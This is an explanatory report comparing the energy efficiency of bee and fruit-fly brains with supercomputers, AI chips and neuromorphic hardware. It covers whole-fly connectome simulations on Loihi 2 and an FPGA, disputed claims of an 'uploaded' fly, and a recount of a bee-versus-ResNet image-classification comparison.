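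AI chips have much higher ratings because makers quote them at low precision and at the highest speed the arithmetic units can reach. The H100's rating comes to 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that Lux, a new machine with just over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X chips, is rated at 317 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 exaflops in 8-bit and 40 exaflops in 4-bit. At about 1,400 watts per chip, AMD's rated maximum, the 4-bit figure comes to about 7 × 10¹² operations per joule.

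In practice, chips often fall far short of these ratings. The B300 did 3.6 billion multiply-accumulates per token, or 7.2 billion operations. With one user, it did about 7 × 10⁹ operations per joule, a tenth of what KAIROS does in 64-bit arithmetic, even though the B300 mostly used 8-bit numbers.

Embedded processors, such as those in robots and phones, use the same kind of circuits as larger chips. Their main advantage is that they draw only a few watts, but they don't necessarily do more operations per joule. The simulated robot chip draws 3.9 watts, nearly 400,000 times as much as a bee's brain.

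Neuromorphic chips are built around neuron-like units that communicate by spikes and keep memory beside computation. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2025) explains that a spike is either present or absent, so a synapse can simply add its strength to the receiving neuron's total, without multiplication. Units that receive no spikes use little energy. The paper cites reports of spiking networks that match the accuracy of conventional networks while using up to 100 times less energy.

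They also warn that operation counts are a poor predictor of a neuromorphic chip's energy use, which depends heavily on the hardware. One method they describe assumes four memory accesses for a multiply-accumulate and three for an addition. Removing the multiplication would then save only a quarter of the accesses. Much of the benefit therefore has to come from keeping memory close to the computation and skipping inactive synapses.

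IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million neurons, as many as a bee's brain, and runs on 65 milliwatts, according to the title of a paper that Rabaey cites. That is 6,500 times the power a bee's brain uses. Published figures for both TrueNorth and Intel's first Loihi chip are roughly 25 picojoules per synaptic event, or 4 × 10¹⁰ events per joule.

| Machine and task | Operation counted | Operations per joule |
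|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, equations with mostly zero coefficients | 64-bit | 6 × 10⁸ |
| B300, small language model, one user | Mostly 8-bit | 7 × 10⁹ |
| B300, small language model, sixteen users | Mostly 8-bit | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| TrueNorth and Loihi | Synaptic event | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| KAIROS, Green500 test | 64-bit | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| El Capitan, mixed-precision test | Mixed | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| H100, rated maximum | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² |
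| MI355X, rated maximum | 4-bit | 7 × 10¹² |

### Why the units are not interchangeable

The operations in the table differ in how much work they do. In the simplest design, the number of gates in a multiplier grows with the square of its bit width, so a 64-bit multiplier needs about 256 times as many gates as a 4-bit one. Carlsmith estimates that a synaptic event is equivalent to between 1 and 100 FLOP, depending on how much of the synapse's behaviour matters.

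The figures also cover different equipment. The Green500 measures a whole computer, including its memory and the network between processors, while the H100's rating covers one chip and the memory packaged with it. The B300 figures include the board but not the rest of the server.

A chip's rated speed is a maximum, whereas operation counts for the bee usually assume a realistic rate of spiking. If every neuron fired as fast as it could, the bee's count would be far higher, but its brain could not supply the energy. Comparing the chip's rated speed with the bee's realistic count therefore also makes the chip look better against the bee than it would in use.

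### The size of the gap

The table below assumes the bee's brain uses 10 microwatts and gives the efficiency gap for three operation counts. The highest, 10¹³ per second, is Sejnowski and Churchland's figure. The middle one, 10¹⁰, is the best estimate for an efficient simulation with simple neurons, and the lowest, 10⁹, assumes one simple event per synapse per second. The last two rows use round numbers close to the rated maximums of AI chips.

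| Machine | Operations per joule | Bee at 10¹³ per second (10¹⁸ per joule) | Bee at 10¹⁰ per second (10¹⁵ per joule) | Bee at 10⁹ per second (10¹⁴ per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, small language model, one user | 7 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 140,000 | 14,000 |
| KAIROS, 64-bit | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| AI chip, rated, 16-bit | 10¹² | 10⁶ | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI chip, rated, 4-bit | 10¹³ | 10⁵ | 100 | 10 |

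The gap ranges from a factor of 10 to a factor of 140 million. The choice of operation count changes it by a factor of 10,000, and the choice of machine by a factor of about 1,400. Uncertainty about the brain's power matters less, because if the true figure is anywhere from 2 to 50 microwatts, each gap would change by at most a factor of five in either direction.

Operation counts cause the same problem for larger brains. *Data Gravity* puts the human brain at 10¹⁸ operations per second on 20 watts. That operation count is a thousand times Carlsmith's rough figure, so it makes the brain seem a thousand times more efficient for the same energy use.

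With Sejnowski and Churchland's operation count, the bee's brain is about ten million (10⁷) times more efficient than KAIROS. This matches their 1993 claim only by coincidence. By their figures, the bee's advantage over Mead's 1990 microprocessor was a factor of 10¹¹, and computers have since improved enough to reduce it to 10⁷.

The brain's low precision is a reason to prefer the lower rows of the table. A noisy synapse is far less precise than a 64-bit multiplication, and Ho and colleagues cite estimates of around 4 bits for the brain's operations. But a chip approaches its rated speed only when it can reuse data heavily, and simulating a brain mostly doesn't allow that.

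Counting synaptic events in both the brain and the computer avoids much of this trouble. Suppose a computer stores each of the bee's billion synapses in 4 bytes, one for its strength and three to identify the receiving neuron. Reading those 32 bits from DRAM takes about 160 picojoules, while adding the strength to the receiving neuron's total takes about 0.03. At a billion events per second, the memory reads alone would draw 0.16 watts, or 16,000 times the power of the bee's brain. If the computer kept all 4 gigabytes in on-chip memory, at a hundredth of the energy per byte, the reads would draw 1.6 milliwatts, or 160 times the bee's power. A neuromorphic chip that uses 25 picojoules per event would draw 25 milliwatts, or 2,500 times the bee's power.

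These ratios would be about a third as large at Shor's central rate of 0.3 events per synapse per second. Including the energy needed to update the neurons would raise them. They also assume that a synapse does no more useful work than one addition, and if it does more, the brain's advantage is larger. On current evidence, a gap of between a hundred and some tens of thousands is easier to defend than one of ten million. Its size within that range depends mainly on where the computer keeps its data.

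### How fast hardware efficiency is improving

The number of operations a computer does per joule doubled about every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and has doubled about every 2.7 years since, according to the studies that Ho and colleagues cite. Until about 2004, engineers could lower the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. Because the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, each new generation used much less of it. But below a certain voltage, transistors leak too much when off and carry too little current when on, so the supply voltage has settled at around 0.7 volts.

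Efficiency has still risen well beyond the limit of about 10⁹ operations per joule that Mead foresaw. KAIROS, as a complete machine, achieves 73 times that. Mead gave 10⁵ operations per joule for a complete computer in 1990, so efficiency has doubled about every 1.8 years since then, although his operations were probably simpler than KAIROS's.

Much of the recent improvement came from better designs and lower precision. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, Google engineers found that energy per operation fell only 2.6-fold on average between the 45- and 7-nanometre generations, which are roughly a decade apart. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, it improves 13-fold in a decade, so smaller transistors may explain only about a fifth of that factor.

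The same comparison by Manohararajah and Thangarasa shows that the improvement was also uneven. The energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, and for access to small on-chip memories by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, while the energy to drive a given length of wire fell less than twofold. The energy for DRAM access fell 6.3-fold because manufacturers moved the memory closer to the processor, not because the circuits shrank. A program that uses most of its energy to move data, as a brain simulation would, therefore gains less from each new generation of chips than their arithmetic ratings suggest.

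The Green500 record has stood since November 2025, but this is little evidence of a physical limit. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the lack of new supercomputers to AI companies buying up the memory and the best chips. Google Cloud reports that its Ironwood TPU causes 3.7 times less carbon emission per FLOP than the earlier TPU v5p. This is Google's own figure and includes emissions from manufacturing, so it is only indirect evidence that energy efficiency is still rising.

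Buyers have had limited reason to prioritize energy efficiency. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity if run at full power for five years.

### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency that conventional digital chips could reach by adding the minimum energy for transistors to the minimum for wires:

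energy per FLOP = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²

They gave each quantity a range. For example, one 4-bit operation might switch 30 to 3,000 transistors, and each switch might use 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit for erasing a bit. The average wire might be 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, and the supply voltage might be 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw.

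The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a typical error of about a factor of five either way. The comparison with the H100 assumes that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and it leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, chips would reach that level around 2044.

The room for improvement may be larger at 4 bits, because real chips have gained less from low precision than this assumption implies. Lux's rated speed only doubles from 8 bits to 4. The same limit leaves room for a 670-fold improvement over the MI355X's 4-bit rating of 7 × 10¹² operations per joule.

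A chip at this limit would be about 200 times less efficient than a bee's brain if the brain does 10¹³ operations per second, but about five times more efficient if it does 10¹⁰. The estimate is optimistic because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from memory. It doesn't cover analog circuits or chips that compute inside their memory, which are the approaches most like a brain, so those could in principle do better.

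To reduce the energy spent moving data, Manohararajah and Thangarasa designed a chip for one type of model, with all the weights stored on the chip beside the arithmetic units. In simulation, it runs Qwen3-1.7B using 3.4 times the energy of the arithmetic alone, or about 3 millijoules per token. That is roughly 330 times less than the B300 uses for one user, with no improvement in the transistors. Nobody has built the chip yet. It could load new weights but could not run a model with a different structure.

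## Simulating a whole fly brain

Researchers have mapped every neuron in the fruit fly's brain and run the result on several kinds of hardware, which provides a direct check on the computing resources needed to emulate an insect's brain. Such a map of neurons and the synapses between them is called a connectome. The FlyWire Consortium completed one of an adult fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. To make a connectome, researchers stain the brain with heavy metals, cut it into thin slices and image them with an electron microscope (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which took 33 person-years for the first version of FlyWire.

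### From a wiring diagram to a running model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a working simulation by treating every neuron as the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Two numbers describe each neuron at any moment: its voltage, v, and the input it is currently receiving from its synapses, g. They change according to two equations:

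dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here V_rest is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. With no input, v drifts back to rest over about 20 milliseconds, and g fades four times faster. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, returns to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. After a further delay of 1.8 milliseconds from the spike, g changes in every neuron that it connects to:

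change in g = ± 0.275 millivolts × number of synapses

The sign of each connection depends on the transmitter the sending neuron releases, which separate software predicts from the microscope images. Shiu and colleagues assumed that neurons releasing GABA or glutamate inhibit their targets and that all others excite them.

Solving the equations for a single synapse shows that one spike raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so about 160 excitatory synapses have to deliver a spike at nearly the same time to make a resting neuron fire. One neuron can supply many of these, because pairs of neurons often share several synapses and a few pairs share more than a thousand.

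Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a feeding motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. The other numbers came from the connectome or from earlier measurements and models of flies.

A computer solves these equations in short time steps, usually of 0.1 milliseconds. At each step, v moves 0.5% of the way towards its target and g loses 2% of its value. Shiu and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons from an earlier release of the map. Later versions have about 140,000, and they merge the 50 million synapses into 15 million connections, one for each pair of linked neurons. Merging loses nothing in this model, because the model ignores where on a neuron each synapse is.

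### What the model predicted

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the jointed tube it feeds with. When Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire, a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring.

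The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. Shiu and colleagues activated each type in the model and noted whether MN9 fired. They then bred flies in which red light switched on the same neurons, and watched whether the proboscis moved. In the model, 11 types made MN9 fire, and 10 of them made real flies extend the proboscis. Of the other 95 types, 4 also had some effect in real flies.

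The model correctly predicted the results for 101 of the 106 neuron types in the screen, or 95%, but predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87% because only 14 types had any effect. The better evidence is that 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were right. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this screen.

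Some of the predictions were new. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though even strong activation did not cancel the response to strong sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed both results. The model also identified six types of neuron that a fly should need in order to drink water, and silencing five of them made real flies less likely to extend the proboscis.

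The second test was on the grooming circuit, which had not been used to fit the model. Activating 147 touch-sensitive antennal neurons in the model also activated the main neurons already known to trigger antennal grooming. Two groups of these touch neurons connect directly to one key cell, but only one group made it fire, both in the model and in recordings from flies. In the model, the other group also excites three inhibitory neurons that connect to the same cell. This may be why that group doesn't make the cell fire, but nobody has tested the explanation in a fly.

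All these predictions concern which neurons influence which others in a brain with no other activity. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate. When they changed the fitted number by 30%, accuracy fell only to between 85% and 88%. The assumption about glutamate mattered more. When they made glutamate excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false positive rate in the 106-type screen rose from 1% to 16%. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* notes that most published models of this kind have so far predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings.

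### Speed on three kinds of hardware

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of neurons and the time step. A later connectome of a male fly includes the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Ye used it to build the 166,700-neuron model, which needs 1.7 billion neuron updates per simulated second, as calculated earlier.

Delivering spikes can add far less computation than updating neurons. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), Wang, Theilman and colleagues repeated the sugar experiment with about 20 stimulated neurons. Only 0.3% of the brain became active, and the average neuron fired once every ten seconds. With 15 million connections, that is about 1.5 million spike deliveries per second, a thousandth of the number of neuron updates. If every neuron fired 40 times a second, there would be 600 million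 deliveries per second.

Wang and colleagues took 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of the sugar experiment on a conventional processor running Brian 2, the simulator Shiu and colleagues had used. They then made every neuron fire at random, at average rates from 0.5 to 40 spikes per second. The running time was 10 seconds at the lowest rate and 14 at the highest. Having 80 times as many spikes lengthened it by only 38%, because Brian 2 spends most of its time on work that doesn't depend on spikes.

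Software makes a large difference even on ordinary processors. Shiu and colleagues reported that simulating one second took about five minutes on a single processor thread, nearly 70 times as long as Wang and colleagues needed. The two groups presumably used different machines and settings, but the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as the speed of conventional hardware.

Wang and colleagues simulated the fly's brain on 12 Loihi 2 chips, Intel's second generation of neuromorphic chip, which have 1,440 small processing cores between them. The cores exchange messages only when neurons spike, so the simulation slows as activity rises. The sugar experiment took 54 milliseconds per simulated second, about 19 times faster than real time. At one spike per neuron per second, each simulated second took 0.28 seconds, and at 40 it took 5.8 seconds. The chips fall behind real time at a little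 over five spikes per neuron per second.

The advantage over Brian 2 therefore shrinks from about 80-fold in a nearly silent brain to less than threefold in a very active one. Wang and colleagues also report a 350-fold speed-up, but only after lengthening Loihi's time step to 1 millisecond, which cuts the number of neuron updates to a tenth. They turned off spike recording for all the timings because recording slows the chips considerably. A simulation whose activity has to be read out, or used to control a body, would lose some of this speed.

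Ye's simulation of the brain and nerve cord, with 25.6 million connections, runs on an inexpensive board with a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Simulating 100 milliseconds of activity took 86.83 milliseconds on average and never more than 93.05 in 2,000 runs, slightly faster than real time. Ye tested the simulation by feeding images of handwritten digits into 3,335 visual neurons. A simple classifier identified 87% of the digits from the activity of 554 other neurons. This tests the hardware but provides little evidence about whether the model sees as a fly does.

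The simulation is usually only slightly faster than real time. In 5 of 28 tests with artificial patterns, some runs took longer than 100 milliseconds, and those with a continuously white image averaged 108 milliseconds. In a simulation of the circuit processing one digit, about 8% of the 0.1-millisecond steps also finished late, though faster steps made up the time. These late steps would hardly affect a robot that exchanged signals with the brain every 15 milliseconds, but they would delay one that needed an answer at every step.

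### Why memory was the bottleneck

The FPGA has 42 units that each update one neuron per clock cycle, so updating all 166,700 neurons takes about 4,000 cycles. At 80 million cycles per second, each time step allows 8,000 cycles, which leaves about half the step for delivering spikes.

Storing the neurons was harder. Each needs 18 bits for its voltage, 18 for its input and 5 for a counter that tracks its recovery after a spike, which comes to 6.83 megabits for the whole nervous system. The chip has 6.27 megabits of fast internal memory. If the neurons were in the separate DRAM chips on the board, every update would have to read 41 bits and write 41 back:

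1.67 × 10⁹ updates per second × 82 bits ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits per second ≈ 17 gigabytes per second

The board's memory connection carries at most 2.56 gigabytes per second, so the simulation would run nearly seven times too slowly. Moving the data would also take far more energy than the arithmetic. At the required speed, memory traffic would draw about 0.7 watts, assuming 5 picojoules per bit, the typical figure for DRAM. The roughly 12 billion additions and multiplications per second would draw about 2 milliwatts at the typical energy of a 16-bit operation.

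Ye made the neurons fit by compressing each one to 24 bits. A neuron recovering from a spike has no voltage or input to store, so those bits can hold its counter instead, and voltages or inputs outside the normal range can be stored less precisely. The compression changed none of the classifier's answers on 10,000 digits. Over 20 seconds of simulated activity, only 42% of spikes exactly matched those of the uncompressed model, but the population's overall activity stayed almost identical. Small rounding errors can change when individual neurons fire, so matching a real fly spike for spike is probably unrealistic for any emulation.

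Spikes in transit also take up memory. Some fly neurons connect to more than 11,000 others, and a straightforward program queues a separate message for each connection. Ye's design queues one short record per spike and looks up the targets when the spike is due to arrive, which reduced the peak size of the queue by about 96%. This works because every connection in the model has the same delay of 1.8 milliseconds. A neuron can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds, so it never has more than one spike in transit. In a real brain, delays vary between connections, and a model that included those differences would save less memory.

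Wang and colleagues had a similar problem on Loihi 2, where each core has just 128 kilobytes for its synapses. The most connected neuron in the fly receives input from 10,356 others, too many for any core to store separately. The team therefore grouped all the inputs of equal strength to a given neuron, since they have the same effect on it. After grouping, no neuron needed more than 165 entries. Another method, which kept the inputs separate, used 20 chips instead of 12 and still had to discard some inputs to the most connected neurons.

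Inputs can be grouped only because their strengths never change. If the model could learn, inputs that started with equal strengths would come to have different ones, and each would need its own entry again. The measured speed and the small number of chips therefore apply to a model that can't form memories.

### Energy per simulated second

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ye reports how much power their hardware used, so the energy figures below are estimates. Intel rates its largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, at a maximum of 2,600 watts for 1,152 chips, or about 2.3 watts per chip. At that rate, twelve chips would draw at most about 27 watts. The estimates also assume 100 watts for a conventional computer under load and 5 watts for the FPGA board, which could plausibly draw from 2 to 10 watts. A fly's brain uses about a microwatt, or a millionth of a joule per second.

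| Platform and activity | Seconds of running time per simulated second | Power, watts (estimated) | Joules per simulated second | Multiple of the fly's brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian 2, sugar experiment | 4.4 | 100 | 440 | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Brian 2, 1 spike per second | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10⁹ |
| Brian 2, 40 spikes per second | 14 | 100 | 1,400 | 1.4 × 10⁹ |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips, sugar experiment | 0.054 | 27 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10⁶ |
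| 12 Loihi 2 chips, 1 spike per second | 0.28 | 27 | 7.5 | 7.5 × 10⁶ |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips, 40 spikes per second | 5.8 | 27 | 160 | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| FPGA board, handwritten digits | 0.87 | 5 | 4 | 4 × 10⁶ |

The sugar experiment makes the chips look too efficient because a living fly's brain is always more active than the simulated one was. One spike per neuron per second is probably closer to normal, although the fly's true average is uncertain. At that rate, the two specialised platforms use between a few million and ten million times as much energy as a fly's brain, and the conventional computer uses about a billion times as much.

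The figures for the specialised platforms are close to the old claim of ten million, but they compare the total energy used by a brain and by one particular simulation, not the energy used per operation. The simulation updates every neuron 10,000 times a second, even when nothing is happening to it.

Better hardware could greatly narrow the energy gap without changing the model. The FPGA board does about 3 billion operations per joule, roughly a twenty-fifth as many as KAIROS, the most efficient supercomputer. A chip that reached 10¹² operations per joule on this task would need 0.012 joules per simulated second, about 12,000 times as much as the fly. No existing chip would reach that efficiency on this task, because the rating holds only when data seldom has to travel far.

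### What the models leave out

The fly's connectome, like the roundworm's, shows how many synapses link two neurons but not how strong or fast they are, or how the receiving cell responds. Mineault calls the connectome an important but partial set of constraints. Shiu and colleagues filled in the missing values by giving every neuron the same properties and every synapse the same strength. Other researchers adjust the unknown values by training the model. Lappalainen and colleagues' network of the fly's visual motion pathway has 734 adjustable parameters, and its activity matches many recordings from real neurons.

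The whole-brain model has no learning, hormones or internal states such as hunger, and no gap junctions or neurons that signal without spikes. Its neurons never fire unless something stimulates them, which explains one of its errors. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, apparently by silencing another inhibitory neuron. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

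The model also missed the role of a neuron type called Usnea, which flies need to respond normally to sugar and water. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works by releasing neuropeptides, slow-acting chemical signals that the model lacks. When they blocked a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced.

Adding these features would change the energy figures by very different amounts. Slow chemical signals need few updates. Spontaneous firing would raise the number of spikes, which would increase energy use only a little in Brian 2 but a lot on Loihi 2. Learning would require the hardware to store and rewrite every connection separately. The estimates in the table apply to a model that captures a small part of what a fly's brain does, and a complete emulation could need considerably more energy.

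### Claims of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced the work in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) and said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Philip Shiu is a scientist at the company.

The 91% figure matches the share of correct predictions in Shiu's 2024 study. Those predictions mostly concerned whether activating or silencing certain neurons would affect feeding or grooming circuits in a brain without a body, so the figure does not measure how closely a virtual fly's behaviour resembles a real one's. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gave the accuracy as 95%, which may come from the screen of 106 neuron types.

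Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the system in more detail. The system connects Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Contact with virtual sugar activates taste neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. Some set walking speed or direction, and others start grooming or feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

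Separate controllers, already trained to imitate a fly's movements, coordinate the legs by turning each command from the brain model into steps or strokes. Eon's engineers used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain, and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The post also describes the activity in the visual system as somewhat "decorative", since it hardly influences what the fly does.

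*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong later that month, accepts that joining the two models was useful engineering but rejects the word "uploaded". Its main objection is that the body's controllers already produce walking, grooming and feeding, so a short program with rules such as "if there is dust, groom" could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. NeuroMechFly's developers had shown similar behaviour without a connectome. The essay would reserve "upload" for a copy that can do everything the original fly could, including in untested situations.

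Andregg replied to such criticism by telling The Verge that there are different levels of upload. The essay argues that by that standard, Shiu's model would have counted as a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body, as would any model that uses anatomical wiring. Independent checks were also difficult at first. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published code for the existing brain model but not for its new connection to the body.

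Repeating the 2024 shuffling test with the body attached would be a stronger demonstration, but Eon does not report doing this in its post. If the virtual fly no longer groomed and fed at the right moments after its connections were scrambled, that would show that the wiring at least selects the behaviour.

Training a network to link a connectome to a body creates a different problem, because the trained network can supply whatever the connectome lacks. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) took a network based on the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, and successfully trained a second network to convert its activity into the movements of a walking fly. Walking is therefore no evidence that a model has captured how a fly's brain works. The Transmitter reported the result in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, two weeks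 after Eon's announcement.

This objection applies to many of the demonstrations that followed the release of the male fly's connectome. By September 2026 people had posted videos of simulated fly brains playing *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* player said that it could play only the one track it had learned, and it made little use of its visual input. But Mineault thinks the new connectome could make simulations much better because it includes the nerve cord that links the brain to the muscles.

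### Scaling up to a bee

A honeybee's brain has six times as many neurons as Ye's model. With the same equations and time step, simulating the bee's brain would take 10¹⁰ neuron updates per second, or about 7 × 10¹⁰ additions and multiplications. This is within the earlier estimate of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ operations per second for an efficient emulation with simple neurons.

Six of Ye's FPGAs could do the arithmetic for a bee's brain, though they would also have to exchange spikes. At 5 watts each, they would draw 30 watts, about three million times as much as the bee's brain. The number of Loihi 2 chips needed depends on the number of synapses. Scaling up from the fly by number of neurons gives about 86 chips, but a billion synapses, 20 times as many as in the fly, would need about 240. Hala Point has several times that many chips.

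Larger machines would have enough memory for a bee-sized version of the fly model. At 41 bits per neuron, a million neurons take up about 5 megabytes, which fits in the on-chip memory of many current processors. If bees have about as many synapses per connected pair as flies do, a billion synapses would merge into some 300 million connections, or about 1.5 gigabytes at 5 bytes each. Such a model could therefore probably run in real time on existing hardware.

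No complete connectome, or wiring diagram, of a honeybee's brain appears to exist, although researchers have mapped parts of bee brains, including the region that bumblebees use for navigation. Correcting a map of the whole honeybee brain would take about 240 person-years if it required as much work per neuron as FlyWire did, though better software could reduce that substantially. Testing the resulting model would also be harder than testing the fly model. Shiu and colleagues could check their predictions because geneticists have bred flies in which light switches individual types of neuron on or off, and honeybee researchers have no comparable collection.

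## Matching insect abilities without copying the brain

A program that matches a bee on a task may need far fewer operations than an emulation of the bee's brain. In 2021 Shor tried to measure this difference for one task, sorting images into categories.

### A bee and a neural network sort images

The bees' results came from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze past a sample picture of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. From the next chamber it could see four pictures on a far wall, each with a tube, and only the tube at the matching picture led to sugar water. The researchers kept moving the pictures so that a bee could not learn a position, and a control test with four identical pictures showed that the bees were not finding the reward by smell.

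During training, which took three days and about 80 rewarded visits per bee, the correct picture was always identical to the sample. In the hardest test, it was a different picture from the same category. The bees chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did no better when the pictures were identical, so Shor suspects that eyesight limited their accuracy. From where the bees chose, each picture covered about 20 × 20 of the eye's roughly 100 × 100 pixels.

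Shor compared the bees with ResNet-12, a network that Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues had tested in 2019 on CIFAR-FS, a set of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in 100 categories. The network received one labelled example from each of five categories absent from its training, then assigned a new photograph to one of them. It was right 72.8% of the time. The bees had only four options, and Shor estimated that their 60% accuracy would drop to about 55% with a fifth. A simpler assumption, that the bees knew the answer on some visits and guessed on the rest, gives 57%. The network did better than either estimate, though the bees' pictures may have been harder to classify because the two kinds of flower looked alike.

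Shor put the bee's computation at 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per choice and the network's at 2 × 10⁷, a thousand times less. The estimate for the bee assumes that a third of its brain works on the task for five seconds. The five seconds is largely a guess. About ten bees made two visits each in a ten-minute test, which allows at most 30 seconds per visit if they entered one at a time. If a bee decides in one second, the estimate falls to 4 × 10⁹ FLOP.

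Counting only a third of the brain is also doubtful. That third represents the mushroom bodies, where bees learn, but the optic lobes process signals from the eyes before they reach the mushroom bodies. Counting the whole brain for five seconds gives 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

### Recounting the network's operations

Shor did not count ResNet-12's operations directly. The estimate starts from ResNet-18, a better-known network that takes about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a 112 × 112 image, and scales it by the number of layers and pixels:

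5 × 10⁸ × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 3 × 10⁷

The post uses 122 instead of 112, which lowers the answer to the published 2 × 10⁷. This error has little effect. The scaling is a larger problem because it assumes that both networks do the same amount of computation per layer and per pixel. ResNet-18 shrinks an image to a quarter of its width before most of its layers process it. ResNet-12 keeps the image at full size through its first three layers, and its last layers have more filters (small grids of weights that a network slides across an image to detect features).

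The layer sizes allow a direct count. ResNet-12 has four blocks of three layers, and the image's width halves after each block. Each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels, so one layer needs:

multiply-accumulates = width × height × 9 × input channels × filters

The first layer has three input channels, one for each colour, and each later layer has one for each filter in the previous layer. The totals below include a small shortcut connection in each block.

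| Block | Image size, pixels | Filters per layer | Multiply-accumulates, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 77 |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 144 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 151 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 151 |
| Total | | | 523 |

If each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, ResNet-12 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, which is 50 times Shor's figure. This reduces the computational saving over the bee from a thousandfold to about twentyfold.

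The gap shrinks further if the network has to do everything the bee did. Shor counted only the image being classified, reasoning that the network could process the labelled examples beforehand. But a bee in the maze had to compare the sample with four pictures whose positions kept changing. A network making the same choice from scratch would have to process five images, which would take about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP. That is a quarter of the bee's estimated total, a small difference given that the estimate for the bee could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

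However, ResNet-12 is more accurate than the bees, and a smaller network can match them. The prototypical network, an older design, scores about 55% on the same benchmark with four layers of 64 filters. It needs about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP per image, or 1.4 × 10⁸ for all five images. Shor's figure was therefore much too low for ResNet-12 but about right for a network that only matches the bees. Such a network makes the choice with roughly 140 times fewer operations than the bee, based on Shor's estimate of the bee's computation.

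### One task against a whole repertoire

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised objections to the comparison in a comment on Shor's post. A bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge depth, whereas the network only has to extract information that helps it classify pictures. Even as a classifier, the bee is probably more versatile, for example with stylised pictures. A bee may also sometimes want to do something else, so it could recognise the right picture 90% of the time but land on it on only 60% of visits.

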